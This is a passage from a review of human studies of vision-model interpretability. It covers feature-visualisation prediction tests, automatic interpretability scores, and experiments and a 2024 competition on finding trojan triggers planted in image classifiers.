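In the original study of 232 classes, workers judged 160 of 1,160 features to be spurious. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) extended the work to all 1,000 classes and found 630 spurious features among 5,000. Of the five features per class, at least one was spurious in 357 classes, and all five were spurious in 15. The task was simple enough to do at scale. According to *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022), 137 workers judged the 3,840 additional features, each completing about 140 tasks.

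The researchers also checked whether a judgement based on five images held for many more. They took 65 images of the class with high activations and asked workers to compare the top five with the bottom five. In the original study, workers found the same pattern in both sets for 95% of features. In the extended study, they did so for 96.5% of core features but only 86.8% of spurious ones, so people are somewhat more likely to be wrong about spurious features, which auditors care about most.

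Sorting the features also makes it possible to test the model. Singla and Feizi added noise to the regions that the features marked and measured how much the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 fell. For the class "drake", noise in any of the spurious regions lowered accuracy by more than 40 percentage points, while noise in any of the core regions lowered it by less than 5, so the model was recognising drakes mainly by their surroundings. The method only works for features that occupy a specific region of the image, and Singla and Feizi warn that it may miss signals such as a person's gender or race.

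### A practical protocol

These studies suggest a way of collecting descriptions that avoids most of the known mistakes:

1. **Prepare the pictures.** Show about 15 top images for each unit with the active regions marked, and some images from the middle of its range with their activations. Do this separately for two probe datasets. Mix in sets for random directions and sets of random images, without telling the annotators which is which.
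2. **Collect independent descriptions.** Ask at least three people, and let them list several patterns or answer that there is none. Ask about objects, colour, texture, shape and image quality in turn, because people tend to stop once they have named an object.
3. **Rewrite each answer as a claim about a single image.** "Contains something long and thin" is true or false of a photograph, whereas "depictions" is true of all of them and excludes nothing.
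4. **Change one property at a time.** If the descriptions disagree about whether colour or shape matters, alter each in the same images and measure the activation.
5. **Test the description on new people and new images.** Give some people only the description and others only the pictures, and have both groups choose between images that activate the unit and similar ones that don't.
6. **Record the disagreements.** Keep the pictures, the minority answers and the names of the probe datasets with the final description.

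The comparison in step 5 shows what to do next. If both groups do well, the description can replace the pictures. If only the people with pictures do well, the description is missing something and needs rewriting, or the feature may have no good name. If only the people with the description do well, the pictures were poorly chosen. If both groups do badly, there may be no pattern that people can use, and it is better to leave the unit without a description than to give it a misleading one.

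At the speed and pay that Hernandez and colleagues report, three descriptions for each of the 2,048 units in a single layer would take about 51 hours of work and cost about $490, not including testing. That is modest, but for a model with hundreds of thousands of units, it would make sense to reserve the full procedure for those that most affect the answers being investigated.

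## Testing whether the pictures let people predict the model

If explanatory pictures work, people who have studied them should be able to predict how a model will respond to new images. HIVE ran a similar test on the final answers of whole classifiers. Since 2020, researchers have run forward prediction tests on single units inside a network, which have no class name to guide people.

### A choice between two images

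Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, designed the test that most later studies use. It works as follows:

1. Rank a collection of photographs by how strongly they activate a unit.
2. Show a participant reference pictures, usually nine that activate the unit strongly and nine that activate it weakly. These can be photographs or synthesised images.
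3. Show two new photographs, called query images, one from near the top of the ranking and one from the bottom.
4. Ask which of the two activates the unit more strongly.

Guessing gives 50% accuracy. Participants can do the task without knowing what a unit is. Borowski and colleagues told people without a technical background that the strongly activating pictures were a computer program's "favorite images", and asked them which query image would also be a favourite.

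The query images largely determine how hard the test is. Suppose the reference pictures for a unit all show yellow cars in car parks. If the query images are another parked yellow car and a seal, people will choose correctly no matter whether they think the unit responds to yellow, to cars or to parked cars. If the query images are a lemon and a red car, people with different interpretations will give different answers, so some will be wrong.

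Borowski and colleagues wanted to measure the best that people could do, so they made the choice easy. The strong query image was always among the 110 most activating of 50,000 photographs, and the weak one was among the 20 least activating. The participants' scores are therefore close to an upper limit on how much the pictures help.

### Photographs against synthetic images

Borowski and colleagues tested GoogLeNet (Inception V1) with synthetic images made by Olah and colleagues' method. They included photographs only as a simple baseline.

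Ten people familiar with convolutional networks took part in the first experiment, which covered 45 feature maps. Without reference pictures, they did little better than chance. They were right 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% with photographs. When they were right, they answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs and were more often very confident.

A second experiment tested 23 people, of whom ten were experts and 13 were not, and varied the number of reference pictures.

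| Reference pictures | Synthetic | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: nine strong, nine weak | 82% | 92% |
| Second experiment: nine strong, nine weak | 72% | 91% |
| Second experiment: one strong | 65% | 73% |

The score for photographs barely changed between the experiments, but the score for synthetic images fell by ten percentage points. The often-quoted 82% may therefore overstate how well synthetic images work. Photographs did better in every setup tested.

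Showing nine pictures instead of one tended to raise accuracy, and so did adding weakly activating pictures. Both helped more with photographs than with synthetic images. The weakly activating pictures may help by showing people where the unit's response ends, or by letting them rule out the wrong query image without understanding the unit. Some participants reported ruling out images this way.

Experts and lay people did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.44). With only 10 experts and 13 lay people, the experiment could have missed a modest difference, but the result encouraged later researchers to recruit large numbers of people online. Choosing feature maps that looked especially interpretable also made little difference, so the results don't depend on a few unusually clear examples.

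One objection is that photographs had an unfair advantage, because the query images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want to know how units behave on natural images. That is a good reason to prefer photographs for this purpose. But the test doesn't measure whether synthetic images reveal responses to things that photographs rarely contain, and revealing such responses is one of the main reasons for synthesising images.

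The synthetic images also activated the units about ten times as strongly as the photographs did. Borowski and colleagues tried stopping the optimisation once the activations were similar, but the resulting images hardly resembled anything meaningful.

Results also varied widely between feature maps. For one map, four of the ten participants chose correctly with synthetic images and nine with photographs. For another, the numbers were reversed, so it makes sense to look at both kinds of picture even though photographs are better on average.

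### Predicting the effect of covering part of an image

Asking participants to choose between two photographs doesn't test Olah and colleagues' claim that synthetic images are better at showing what causes an activation. For the channel whose top photographs all show a dog with a tennis ball, a participant could choose another photograph of a dog with a ball without knowing whether the dog or the ball activates the channel.

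In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues therefore asked people to predict how changing an image would affect a unit's activation. They took a photograph that strongly activated the unit and made two copies, each with a plain square covering 16% of the picture. They placed one square where it reduced the activation most and the other where the activation stayed highest. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more strongly. If the unit responds to dogs' heads, for example, the correct copy is the one with the head still visible.

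The experiment covered 18 units of GoogLeNet and had five conditions, with 50 online participants in each:

- nine synthetic images;
- nine photographs;
- five photographs and four synthetic images;
- nine photographs with everything blurred except the most important region;
- no reference pictures.

Participants were right 68% of the time with synthetic images, 66–67% with each of the other three kinds of reference picture, and 60% without any reference pictures. The pictures helped a little, but synthetic images had no significant advantage over photographs.

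People did better than chance without reference pictures because units often respond to the main object in a photograph. Two simple rules were each right about 63% of the time. One was to choose the copy in which the main object was less covered, and the other was to choose the copy in which the square hid the area with less variation. People who saw nine pictures of what the unit responds to did only about five percentage points better than these rules.

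Carelessness doesn't explain the low scores. Zimmermann and colleagues excluded participants who failed attention checks, and the two lead researchers scored only 1–6% higher when they took the test. But some questions may have been almost impossible, because the two copies sometimes produced similar activations. People tended to do better when the activations differed more. A large square also can't isolate a small detail or a property such as colour.

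Photographs lost their advantage in this test, probably because both query images were copies of the same photograph. Participants could no longer find the right answer by judging overall resemblance to the reference pictures, and had to know which part mattered. This suggests that some of the photographs' advantage in the original test came from resemblance.

### Nine models and harder questions

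GoogLeNet dates from 2014, and larger models might have units that are easier to interpret. A larger model has more units, so each unit may combine fewer patterns. Training on more data also tends to make a model's decisions more like people's.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested this idea with Borowski and colleagues' method. They collected more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 people, covering 767 units in nine models. About 76,000 responses passed all their quality checks. The models differed in four ways:

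- **Size:** from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million.
- **Architecture:** convolutional networks of different widths and depths, and vision transformers.
- **Training data:** about 1 million ImageNet photographs, or 400 million images with text for the CLIP models.
- **Training method:** ordinary training, or training to resist adversarial noise.

With photographs as reference pictures, participants answered correctly about 80% of the time for every model, and most differences between models were not statistically significant. No model was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and the newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, scored lower. More accurate classifiers were no easier to interpret with photographs and may have been harder with synthetic images.

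Photographs were more helpful than synthetic images for every model tested with both. Zimmermann and colleagues did not make synthetic images for the vision transformers because they considered no existing method sound enough. Training ResNet-50 to resist adversarial noise made its synthetic images considerably more helpful, but photographs were still better.

They then made the questions harder for ResNet-50 and its CLIP version. The reference pictures stayed the same, but the query images came from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the unit's activations instead of the extremes. Accuracy fell sharply with photographs and was close to chance with synthetic images, even though an image at the 99th percentile still activates the unit more strongly than 99 out of 100 images do. Units that were easy to interpret in the original test were not necessarily easy to interpret in the harder one.

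This is the study's most important result for anyone who describes units from their top images. In a collection of 50,000, images at the 99th percentile rank hundreds of places down, so people can learn little about them from the top nine, as was the case with the monarch butterfly unit in AlexNet.

The harder test could be unfair if the moderately activating images contain different patterns from the top ones. Zimmermann and colleagues argue against this because the activations form a single peak that tapers off smoothly, with no separate group of strongly activating images. This is only weak evidence, because responses to several patterns can also add up to a smooth distribution. If the patterns do differ, the explanation is flawed as well as the test, because the top pictures leave out some of what the unit responds to.

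### A program in place of the participants

Testing every unit in a model with human participants is too expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that covering GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. Their follow-up, *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024), replaced the participants with a program. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) had already proposed an automatic index of interpretability and used the same kind of human data to validate it.

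The program uses DreamSim, a model trained to judge the similarity of two images as people do. For each query image, it calculates the average similarity to the strongly activating reference pictures and subtracts the average similarity to the weakly activating ones. If Δ₊ is this difference for the strong query image and Δ₋ is the difference for the weak one, the estimated probability of a correct choice is

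*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*α*(Δ₊ − Δ₋))).

Suppose the strong query image has a similarity of 0.6 to the strong reference pictures and 0.3 to the weak ones, so Δ₊ is 0.3. The weak query image has similarities of 0.3 and 0.5 to the same two sets, so Δ₋ is −0.2. With *α* = 4, the probability is 0.88. Zimmermann and colleagues average this probability over 20 pairs of query images for each unit. The constant *α* controls how strongly the probability depends on the difference between Δ₊ and Δ₋, and they set it using human results for only 5% of the units in the earlier study.

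The program's scores match people's very closely. Across individual units, the correlation was 0.80. Each unit's human score came from only about 30 responses, so chance would limit even a perfect predictor to about 0.82. Across models, the correlation was 0.98.

Zimmermann and colleagues also tested the program on units that people had not yet seen. In both GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, they selected the 42 units with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest, and tested them with 236 new participants. People did better on the units that the program had rated easiest than on those it had rated hardest, and its scores correlated with their performance at 0.85. This is stronger evidence than the match with the earlier data, because the program made its predictions before these people were tested.

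They then scored more than 70 million units in 835 models, which would have cost over a billion dollars with human participants. Average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet scoring highest. Most of the differences between models came from their least interpretable units. More accurate classifiers tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of roughly −0.5. The earlier study had included only nine models, too few to establish this relationship. Wider layers tended to score higher, so widening a model's layers may improve interpretability more than adding layers.

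The program has no access to the model and no information about what any unit detects, yet its similarity scores predict people's accuracy in the test almost as well as the noise in the data allows. People may therefore be choosing largely by resemblance. They may also be recognising a pattern that the images share, but images that share a pattern usually look alike too, so the results fit either explanation.

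An above-chance score doesn't mean that a unit has learned anything. The units of an untrained ResNet-50 already scored above chance, apparently because many of them responded to colour. The average score rose to about 0.93 after one pass through the training images, then declined as the classifier became more accurate. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that the network first learns simple features, such as colours and shapes, and later replaces them with complex ones that are harder to recognise.

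### Directions instead of neurons

These human tests all used neurons or feature maps, which often respond to several unrelated patterns. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) tested whether directions in activation space are easier to interpret. They recruited 481 people for three experiments on two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and VGG16.

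For each of 80 neurons per network, the researchers took the 300 photographs that activated it most and used CRAFT to find ten directions in its layer's activations. They kept the direction that was strongest in the most photographs. Participants then took the usual test with either neurons or directions.

Their first experiment also repeated part of the 2023 study. For neurons in ResNet-50, participants were right 78.8% of the time, compared with 83.0% in the earlier study. This is a reasonably good replication, given that the neurons were not exactly the same.

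Colin and colleagues noticed that people could often pass the test using only the subject of the photographs. If the weakly activating pictures all show monkeys and one query image shows a monkey, the other query image is probably correct, whatever the unit responds to. In the second and third experiments, they therefore chose weakly activating pictures from the same ImageNet classes as the strongly activating ones, or from related classes.

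| Experiment | Neurons | Directions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, original test | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet-50, matched subjects | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, matched subjects | 77.1% | 81.5% |

Directions did better than neurons in all three experiments, especially in deeper layers. They also influenced the model's answers at least as much as neurons did. ResNet-50 was significantly easier to interpret than VGG16 when participants saw directions, but not when they saw neurons.

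The improvement is modest, at four to nine percentage points. Colin and colleagues looked through the questions and concluded that matching the subjects had only partly removed the shortcut. They also derived each direction from photographs that activated a single neuron, so the results may not apply to directions learned from all the activations in a layer. Zimmermann and colleagues used their automatic score to compare one model's ordinary units with the features of two kinds of sparse autoencoder, and found no systematic difference. That comparison was exploratory and used a different method of finding directions, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

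### Choosing by elimination

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured how well people could score by elimination alone. They repeated the 2023 test but replaced the strongly activating reference pictures with photographs from the middle of the ranking, around 25,000th out of 50,000. These photographs show almost nothing about what a unit responds to, so people who relied on them would score about 50%.

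Participants were right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, ViT-B/32, both significantly above chance. The original scores were 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for the transformer, which is 23 percentage points above the baseline for ResNet-50 and about 26 for the transformer. Without the baselines, the original scores made ResNet-50 seem slightly easier to interpret.

This casts doubt on the small differences between models in earlier studies. It does not explain the overall result, since participants did much better when they saw the real top images. It also does not explain the drop in accuracy on harder questions, which used the same reference pictures as the easy ones.

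### Matching without a description

Participants in these tests only choose an image and don't have to state what the unit responds to, so someone who notices a vaguely similar colour may give the same answer as someone who has worked out the exact pattern. Borowski and colleagues were often surprised that participants had found the right image, and couldn't tell how they had done it.

A high score shows that people can match new images to the reference pictures. This may be enough for someone who only needs to recognise when a unit will respond strongly, but it is weaker evidence that people understand the unit, particularly when the query images are extreme. A low score is easier to interpret, because people who can't tell even the extremes apart are unlikely to have learned much from the pictures.

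Some recent studies do ask raters for a description. Zhou and colleagues ran a small pilot on 100 sparse-autoencoder features. Four people and two AI models saw four synthetic images at a time, without knowing which method had made them. They described what the images had in common and rated how clear it was from 1 to 4. Zhou and colleagues' diffusion method received higher ratings than MACO and Diffexplainer. But images can share a clear theme that isn't what activates the feature, and clarity ratings can't detect this.

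Colin and colleagues' 2026 study is much larger, with about 13,400 responses from 377 people. It compares sparse-autoencoder features from six vision transformers. ViT-S and ViT-B learned from labelled ImageNet photographs, CLIP and SigLIP learned from images and text, and the other two were DINOv2 and DINOv3. For each feature, participants saw a synthetic image made with MACO, nine of the photographs that activated the feature most strongly, and heatmaps showing where in those photographs it responded. They then did one of two tasks.

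In the first task, participants clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the feature to respond. There was no second image to eliminate. The score depends on how the heatmap value at that place ranks among all the values in the photograph. If the clicked value is higher than a share *p* of the others, and the average value is higher than a share *m*, the score is

- 0.5 × *p*/*m* if *p* is below *m*;
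- 0.5 + 0.5 × (*p* − *m*)/(1 − *m*) otherwise.

For example, if the average value is higher than 80% of the values and a participant clicks on a value higher than 90% of them, the score is 0.75. Colin and colleagues describe 0.5 as chance level, but random clicks would average only 0.35 in this example, because most of the photograph has below-average values. People who score slightly below 0.5 may therefore still do better than random clicking.

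In the second task, participants wrote a short description of the feature and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Colin and colleagues used a language model to measure the similarity between participants' descriptions of the same feature.

| Model | Click score | Click score with other heatmaps | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 86.0% | 73.8% | 0.519 | 3.61 |
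| ViT-S | 80.3% | 69.2% | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7% | 72.2% | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6% | 72.4% | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4% | 57.8% | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0% | 64.9% | 0.433 | 3.68 |

Colin and colleagues conclude that the four general-purpose models are less interpretable than ViT-B, which is about the same size. The low click scores of SigLIP and DINOv2 support this well, but the evidence for CLIP and DINOv3 is weaker. When Colin and colleagues scored the same clicks with a second method of making heatmaps, CLIP and DINOv3 came within two percentage points of ViT-B and overtook ViT-S.

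As in the earlier studies, better performance did not make a model easier to interpret. Neither the click scores nor the descriptions correlated significantly with accuracy on any of three visual tasks, though with six models only a very strong correlation would have been significant. Models whose features responded to small, well-defined regions tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.91 for the click scores. Colin and colleagues suggest training models to have more such features. The correlation may come partly from how the variables were measured, because the same heatmaps determined both the region sizes and the correct places to click.

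Confidence was a poor guide to success. People were most confident about DINOv2's features, but their click scores and agreement were lowest for that model. A researcher who feels sure of what DINOv2's pictures show has good reason to test that impression.

Scoring descriptions by agreement can reward vague answers. Colin and colleagues also used CLIP to compare each description with crops from the top photographs, and ViT-S and ViT-B again did best. But a description can fit those crops and still name the wrong property. They say they couldn't check the descriptions directly because the vision models offer no reliable way to judge whether a sentence matches a feature. A second group of people could do much of this checking by choosing between two query images using only the description.

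## Testing whether the pictures help people find a planted fault

Someone who wants to understand a classifier usually cares more about finding its faults than about predicting one unit's response. Testing whether pictures help with this is hard because nobody has a complete list of a real classifier's faults. If a participant concludes from synthesised images that the model mistakes forks for insects, the researchers may be unable to check whether this is true.

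Researchers who plant a trojan in a model know what the fault is, so they can check whether people have found it. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) therefore judges explanations by whether they help people discover trojans. Trojans also resemble the faults that ordinary testing misses, because test photographs reveal a trojan only if they happen to contain its trigger. Explanations that use photographs from a dataset have the same limitation. A synthesised picture could in principle show a trigger that is missing from every available photograph.

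### Twelve trojans and nine kinds of picture

Casper and colleagues planted twelve trojans in a ResNet-50 by retraining it on ImageNet with a small share of the images altered or relabelled. Each trojan makes the network give one particular wrong answer. For example, the network labels any photograph with a smiley emoji added to it as a "bullfrog".

| Kind of trigger | Triggers | How often the trigger works |
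|---|---|---|
| Patch pasted into the image | smiley emoji, clownfish, green star, strawberry | 92–98% |
| Style applied to the whole image | jaguar, elephant skin, jellybeans, wood grain | 82–100% |
| Object that is naturally in the image | fork, apple, sandwich, doughnut | 31–43% |

The study compared nine methods. Four used activation maximisation, applied either to the score of the wrong class or to neurons inside the network. Two of these used Fourier parameterisation, and the other two used a small "pattern network" that draws the image. Another four made patches to paste into photographs. The ninth, TABOR, comes from computer security and searches for a small change to the image that produces the wrong answer. For each trojan, every method made 100 pictures, and participants saw the ten that scored best on the method's own objective.

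Ten groups of 100 people took part. Nine groups each saw the pictures from a different method, and the tenth saw the pictures from all nine. For each trojan, participants chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The results below are averages over the four triggers of each kind.

| Method | Patches | Styles | Objects | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator patches, adjusted one at a time | 51% | 12% | 80% | 47% |
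| Generator patches, retrained generator | 42% | 13% | 71% | 42% |
| Natural patches (SNAFUE) | 29% | 10% | 77% | 39% |
| Class score, pattern network | 62% | 6% | 45% | 37% |
| Patches optimised directly | 48% | 18% | 25% | 30% |
| Inner neurons, pattern network | 29% | 10% | 33% | 24% |
| TABOR | 20% | 27% | 9% | 18% |
| Class score, Fourier | 12% | 13% | 11% | 12% |
| Inner neurons, Fourier | 11% | 18% | 7% | 12% |
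| All nine together | 58% | 8% | 81% | 49% |

People did best, at 49%, when shown all the pictures together, though this was not significantly better than the best single method. With pictures made by Fourier parameterisation, a standard technique, they did no better than guessing. They did three times as well with pictures made by the pattern network for the same class scores, so the choice of constraint made a large difference.

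Results differed sharply by kind of trigger, which the overall averages don't show. People found most of the objects with the three best methods, but they chose the right style less often than chance, even with all nine kinds of picture to look at. The three kinds of trigger are not perfectly comparable, because people chose among images for patches and styles but among words for objects.

Heatmaps did badly even on an easier task. Casper and colleagues tested whether 16 heatmap methods marked a patch trigger in images that already contained it. Only one method, which covers parts of the image in turn, consistently did better than a program that just marks edges.

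### The network that took forks for cicadas

One of the object trojans makes the network answer "cicada" when a photograph contains a fork. It works in 30.8% of such photographs. Participants saw ten pictures made for the class "cicada" and had to pick the fork from the eight options.

When people saw generator patches adjusted one at a time, 98% chose the fork. The share was 90% for directly optimised patches, 83% for class-score pictures drawn by a pattern network, and 71% for natural patches. It was only 1% for TABOR's pictures and 1% for those from the retrained generator. Random guessing would have produced about 12 correct answers in each group, so these last two sets of pictures must have led people towards a different option.

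The retrained generator's failure is surprising because the same method scored 86–100% on the other three objects. Evidently, a method can work on several trojans and still fail on the next one. The group that saw all nine kinds of picture scored 88%, which is less than the best method achieved alone, but an auditor wouldn't know in advance which method that was.

None of the nine methods simply ranks photographs by their "cicada" score, although top-activating photographs did better than synthetic images in Borowski and colleagues' tests. Ranking photographs takes much less computation, and it might also have exposed the fork, since forks are common in ordinary photographs. It would be less likely to reveal a pasted green star.

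### Patches drawn by an image generator

The two generator methods produce "robust feature-level adversaries". These are patches that change a network's answer when someone pastes them into a photograph, and that consist of recognisable features instead of fine noise. The procedure for the fork trojan would be:

1. Have an image generator, BigGAN, draw a small patch.
2. Paste the patch into many photographs at random positions, with random changes such as resizing.
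3. Run the photographs through the network and measure how far its answers are from "cicada".
4. Adjust the generator's internal activations to bring the answers closer, and repeat.

The other version adjusts the generator's weights instead, so that it can then produce many different patches quickly. In both versions, the patch has to work in varied surroundings, and the generator tends to produce things that look like objects. Both of these properties probably help when the trigger is an object.

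### Searching for natural patches

Casper and colleagues give three reasons for preferring patches cut from real images. People often find synthetic features hard to describe. Even when people can describe one, it may affect the network through a pattern they don't notice. And real failures often come from unusual natural features or combinations of them.

Their method, SNAFUE (Search for Natural Adversarial Features Using Embeddings), uses synthetic patches to find natural ones:

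1. Make ten synthetic patches with the generator.
2. Run them and 265,457 natural patches through the network, and record the activations in the layer before the class scores.
3. Give more weight to the synthetic patches that fool the network best, and to activations that are similar across the synthetic patches.
4. Take the 300 natural patches whose activations are most like those of any synthetic patch, leaving out any for which the network ranks the target class among its top ten answers.
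5. Paste each of the 300 into 50 photographs and keep the ten that most increase the probability of the target class.

The weight for an activation in step 3 is 1 minus the ratio of its standard deviation to its mean, or zero if that is negative. If three synthetic patches produce activations of 4, 5 and 6, the mean is 5, the standard deviation is 1 and the weight is 0.8. If only one patch produces a nonzero activation, as with 0, 0 and 6, the standard deviation is larger than the mean and the weight is zero.

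Step 5 ensures that each natural patch affects the network but doesn't show which property of the patch is responsible, so the second reason for preferring natural patches is only partly convincing. SNAFUE did slightly worse overall than the generator patches it started from, but the survey measured only whether people could pick the trigger, not whether they understood why a patch worked.

SNAFUE also found faults that nobody had planted. Pasting a cat onto an envelope could make an ordinary ResNet-18 classify the image as "carton", and adding a young child to a tandem bicycle could make it classify the image as "tricycle". Casper and colleagues attribute these mistakes to biases in the training data. Other mistakes, such as associating red and orange cars with fiddler crabs, seem to come from how the network represents images.

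SNAFUE selected 50,000 natural patches for 5,000 pairs of classes that the network tended to confuse. Of these patches, 6.9% had a success rate of at least 50%, compared with 10.4% of patches cut from photographs of the target class itself. Between unrelated classes, such as clothing and traffic objects, only one patch in 1,000 reached that rate, so the method is mainly useful for finding confusions between similar classes.

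### Why inner neurons and styles were harder

Casper and colleagues tested whether visualising neurons inside the network helps people find a trigger, since some of those neurons must respond to it. They doubled the activation of each neuron in the layer before the class scores, measured how much this raised the score of the wrong class on ordinary photographs, and visualised the ten neurons with the largest effect. With the pattern network, these pictures helped people less than pictures for the class score, 24% against 37%.

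They suggest that the network uses several neurons together to recognise a trigger, and that pictures of ten separate neurons contain many distracting features. How they chose the neurons may also have contributed. A neuron that responds only to forks is inactive in most photographs, and doubling an activation of zero changes nothing. The procedure would therefore tend to pick neurons that detect ordinary features of cicadas.

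Almost every method failed on styles. There were a few partial successes, with 45% of participants identifying jellybeans from TABOR's pictures and 43% identifying elephant skin from the retrained generator's. Four of the nine methods can only make small patches, which are poorly suited to showing a change in the whole image. People may also have trouble describing what the pictures show, because they tend to look for an object first, as they did in Laina and colleagues' experiments with blurry photographs.

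### The 2024 competition

Casper and his co-organisers turned the test into a competition, which ended in March 2024. MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* describes its two challenges. In the first, teams submitted ten pictures or captions for each of the twelve known trojans, and 100 contractors answered the same kind of questions as before. The score to beat was 49%. In the second, teams had one guess to identify each of four secret triggers, all natural objects.

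Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, report that an entry called RFLA-Gen2 set a new record in the first challenge. Like one of the earlier methods, it retrains an image generator to draw patches, but it adds a penalty for patches that resemble the target class. Without that penalty, a method may draw an ordinary cicada, which the network classifies as "cicada" but which reveals nothing about forks. RFLA-Gen2 also uses differences between the predictions of the trojaned network and a normal one.

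FEUD came second. It optimises a patch with a similar penalty, describes the result using CLIP, then gives the patch and description to a diffusion model, which draws a clearer picture. The captions that Moore and Shriver published with their code correctly mention a clownfish, a green star and a fork. But the caption for the jaguar style describes a dog standing in grass. That trojan makes the model answer "vizsla", a breed of dog, so FEUD probably recovered the target class instead of the trigger.

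TextCAVs, which returns words instead of pictures, came third. Prototype Generation, a form of activation maximisation with very weak constraints and a term that favours varied pictures, came fourth. Maximising the class score hid subtle features such as trojans behind the class's ordinary features. Changing the objective only partly solved this problem.

Five teams guessed at the secret triggers. The column headings give each trigger and the wrong answer it produces.

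| Entry | Spoon → lawn mower | Carrot → drum | Chair → coho salmon | Potted plant → punching bag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFLA-Gen2 | wooden spoon | carrot | chair | flowerpot |
| TextCAVs | spoon | carrot | chair | potted plant |
| FEUD | spoon | basket | chair | potted plant |
| Prototype Generation | spoon | carrot | chair | Christmas tree |
| SNAFUE | spoon | barrel | white dog | boxing gloves |

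The organisers accepted "wooden spoon" and "flowerpot", so RFLA-Gen2 and TextCAVs found all four. A barrel looks like a drum, and boxing gloves often appear with punching bags, so with some of its wrong guesses SNAFUE may have found real associations that nobody had planted.

This is stronger evidence than the surveys because the teams had no list of options to choose from and the triggers were weak, working in only 18–40% of images. But the teams were specialists who could practise on twelve trojans with known answers. According to *Towards useful interpretability for medical imaging* (Nicolson, 2024), they also knew which classes were affected and that each trigger was an everyday object.

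### Finding triggers with words

Nicolson, Gal and Noble (2024), in *TextCAVs*, explain how a method can find a trigger without producing a picture. CLIP turns both images and text into lists of numbers that can be compared with each other. TextCAVs learns a conversion *h* from CLIP's lists to the activations of the network under study, using ordinary images and text. For any word or phrase *c*, it can then calculate

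sensitivity = *g* · *h*(CLIP(*c*)),

where *g* is the gradient of the class score with respect to the activations. The result estimates how much the score would rise if the activations moved in the direction of the word. In the layer before the class scores, *g* is simply the list of weights for that class, so the calculation needs no photographs of forks or cicadas.

The words with the highest sensitivity mostly describe the class itself, so for the competition Nicolson subtracted each word's sensitivity in a normal network. Suppose there are two activations, and the weights for "cicada" are (1, 0) in the normal network and (1, 2) in the trojaned one. If "wing" converts to (0.9, 0.1) and "fork" to (0.1, 0.8) in both networks, the sensitivity for "wing" rises from 0.9 to 1.1, and that for "fork" rises from 0.1 to 1.7. The subtraction leaves 0.2 for "wing" and 1.6 for "fork".

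The subtraction is easy when a normal version of the network exists, as it does for a standard ImageNet classifier. Otherwise a person has to decide which words are unexpected. The method also tests only the words it is given. This limit mattered less in the competition because the secret triggers all had short, common names.

Nicolson and colleagues also tested TextCAVs on a planted bias in chest X-rays. They removed from the training data every patient who had a collapsed lung but no support device, such as a tube or pacemaker. They then measured how sensitive the model's "collapsed lung" score was to 5,000 sentences from clinical reports. Of the 50 sentences to which it was most sensitive, 44 mentioned support devices, compared with 13 for a model trained on the normal data. The difference is clear when both models are available, but a result from only one model might be hard to interpret,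 because even the normal model's 13 sentences about devices could look suspicious.

### From planted faults to unknown ones

Casper and colleagues acknowledge that twelve trojans and multiple-choice questions give a limited view of how useful an explanation is. The options could be similar to one another. For the sandwich trigger, Nicolson lists salad, pizza, omelette, sandwich, spaghetti, stir fry, nachos and waffle, so a vague impression of food would not have been enough. But an auditor examining an unfamiliar model has no list that is certain to contain the fault.

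Trojans also tend to be unusually strong associations, which may make them easier to find than ordinary faults. But stronger triggers weren't consistently easier to find. People found the weak object triggers more often than the strong styles, and the two weakest secret triggers were the ones that most teams identified. Recognisability seems to have mattered more. *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition* predicts that heavily constrained pictures will do well because people can recognise the triggers. A real fault may depend on something less familiar, which an image generator could hide.

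Other trojan contests have mostly tested different skills. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026) lists earlier contests on detecting trojans in image classifiers and repairing those classifiers. The paper's own contest asked teams to identify triggers in models that forecast time series.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, came closer to an auditor's situation. They trained models to rely on shortcuts such as a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. These faults were also planted, but they resemble the shortcuts that models learn by accident. In one study, 200 participants rated how willing they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. They saw a heatmap, a ranking of concepts by importance, the most influential training images, or only the model's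 predictions. The researchers told only one of the two groups about possible shortcuts.

No explanation helped people who had not been told about the shortcut. Among those who had, only the concept ranking helped, and only when the shortcut was visible. Casper and colleagues' participants were in some ways closer to the informed group because the trigger was among their options, so their scores probably overstate what people would discover unaided. However, Adebayo and colleagues did not test synthesised pictures, which might show a hospital tag even when none of the available X-rays contains one.

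*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts, and proposes a score for comparing types of explanation. The score can show that an explanation contains the relevant information, but people may still fail to notice it.

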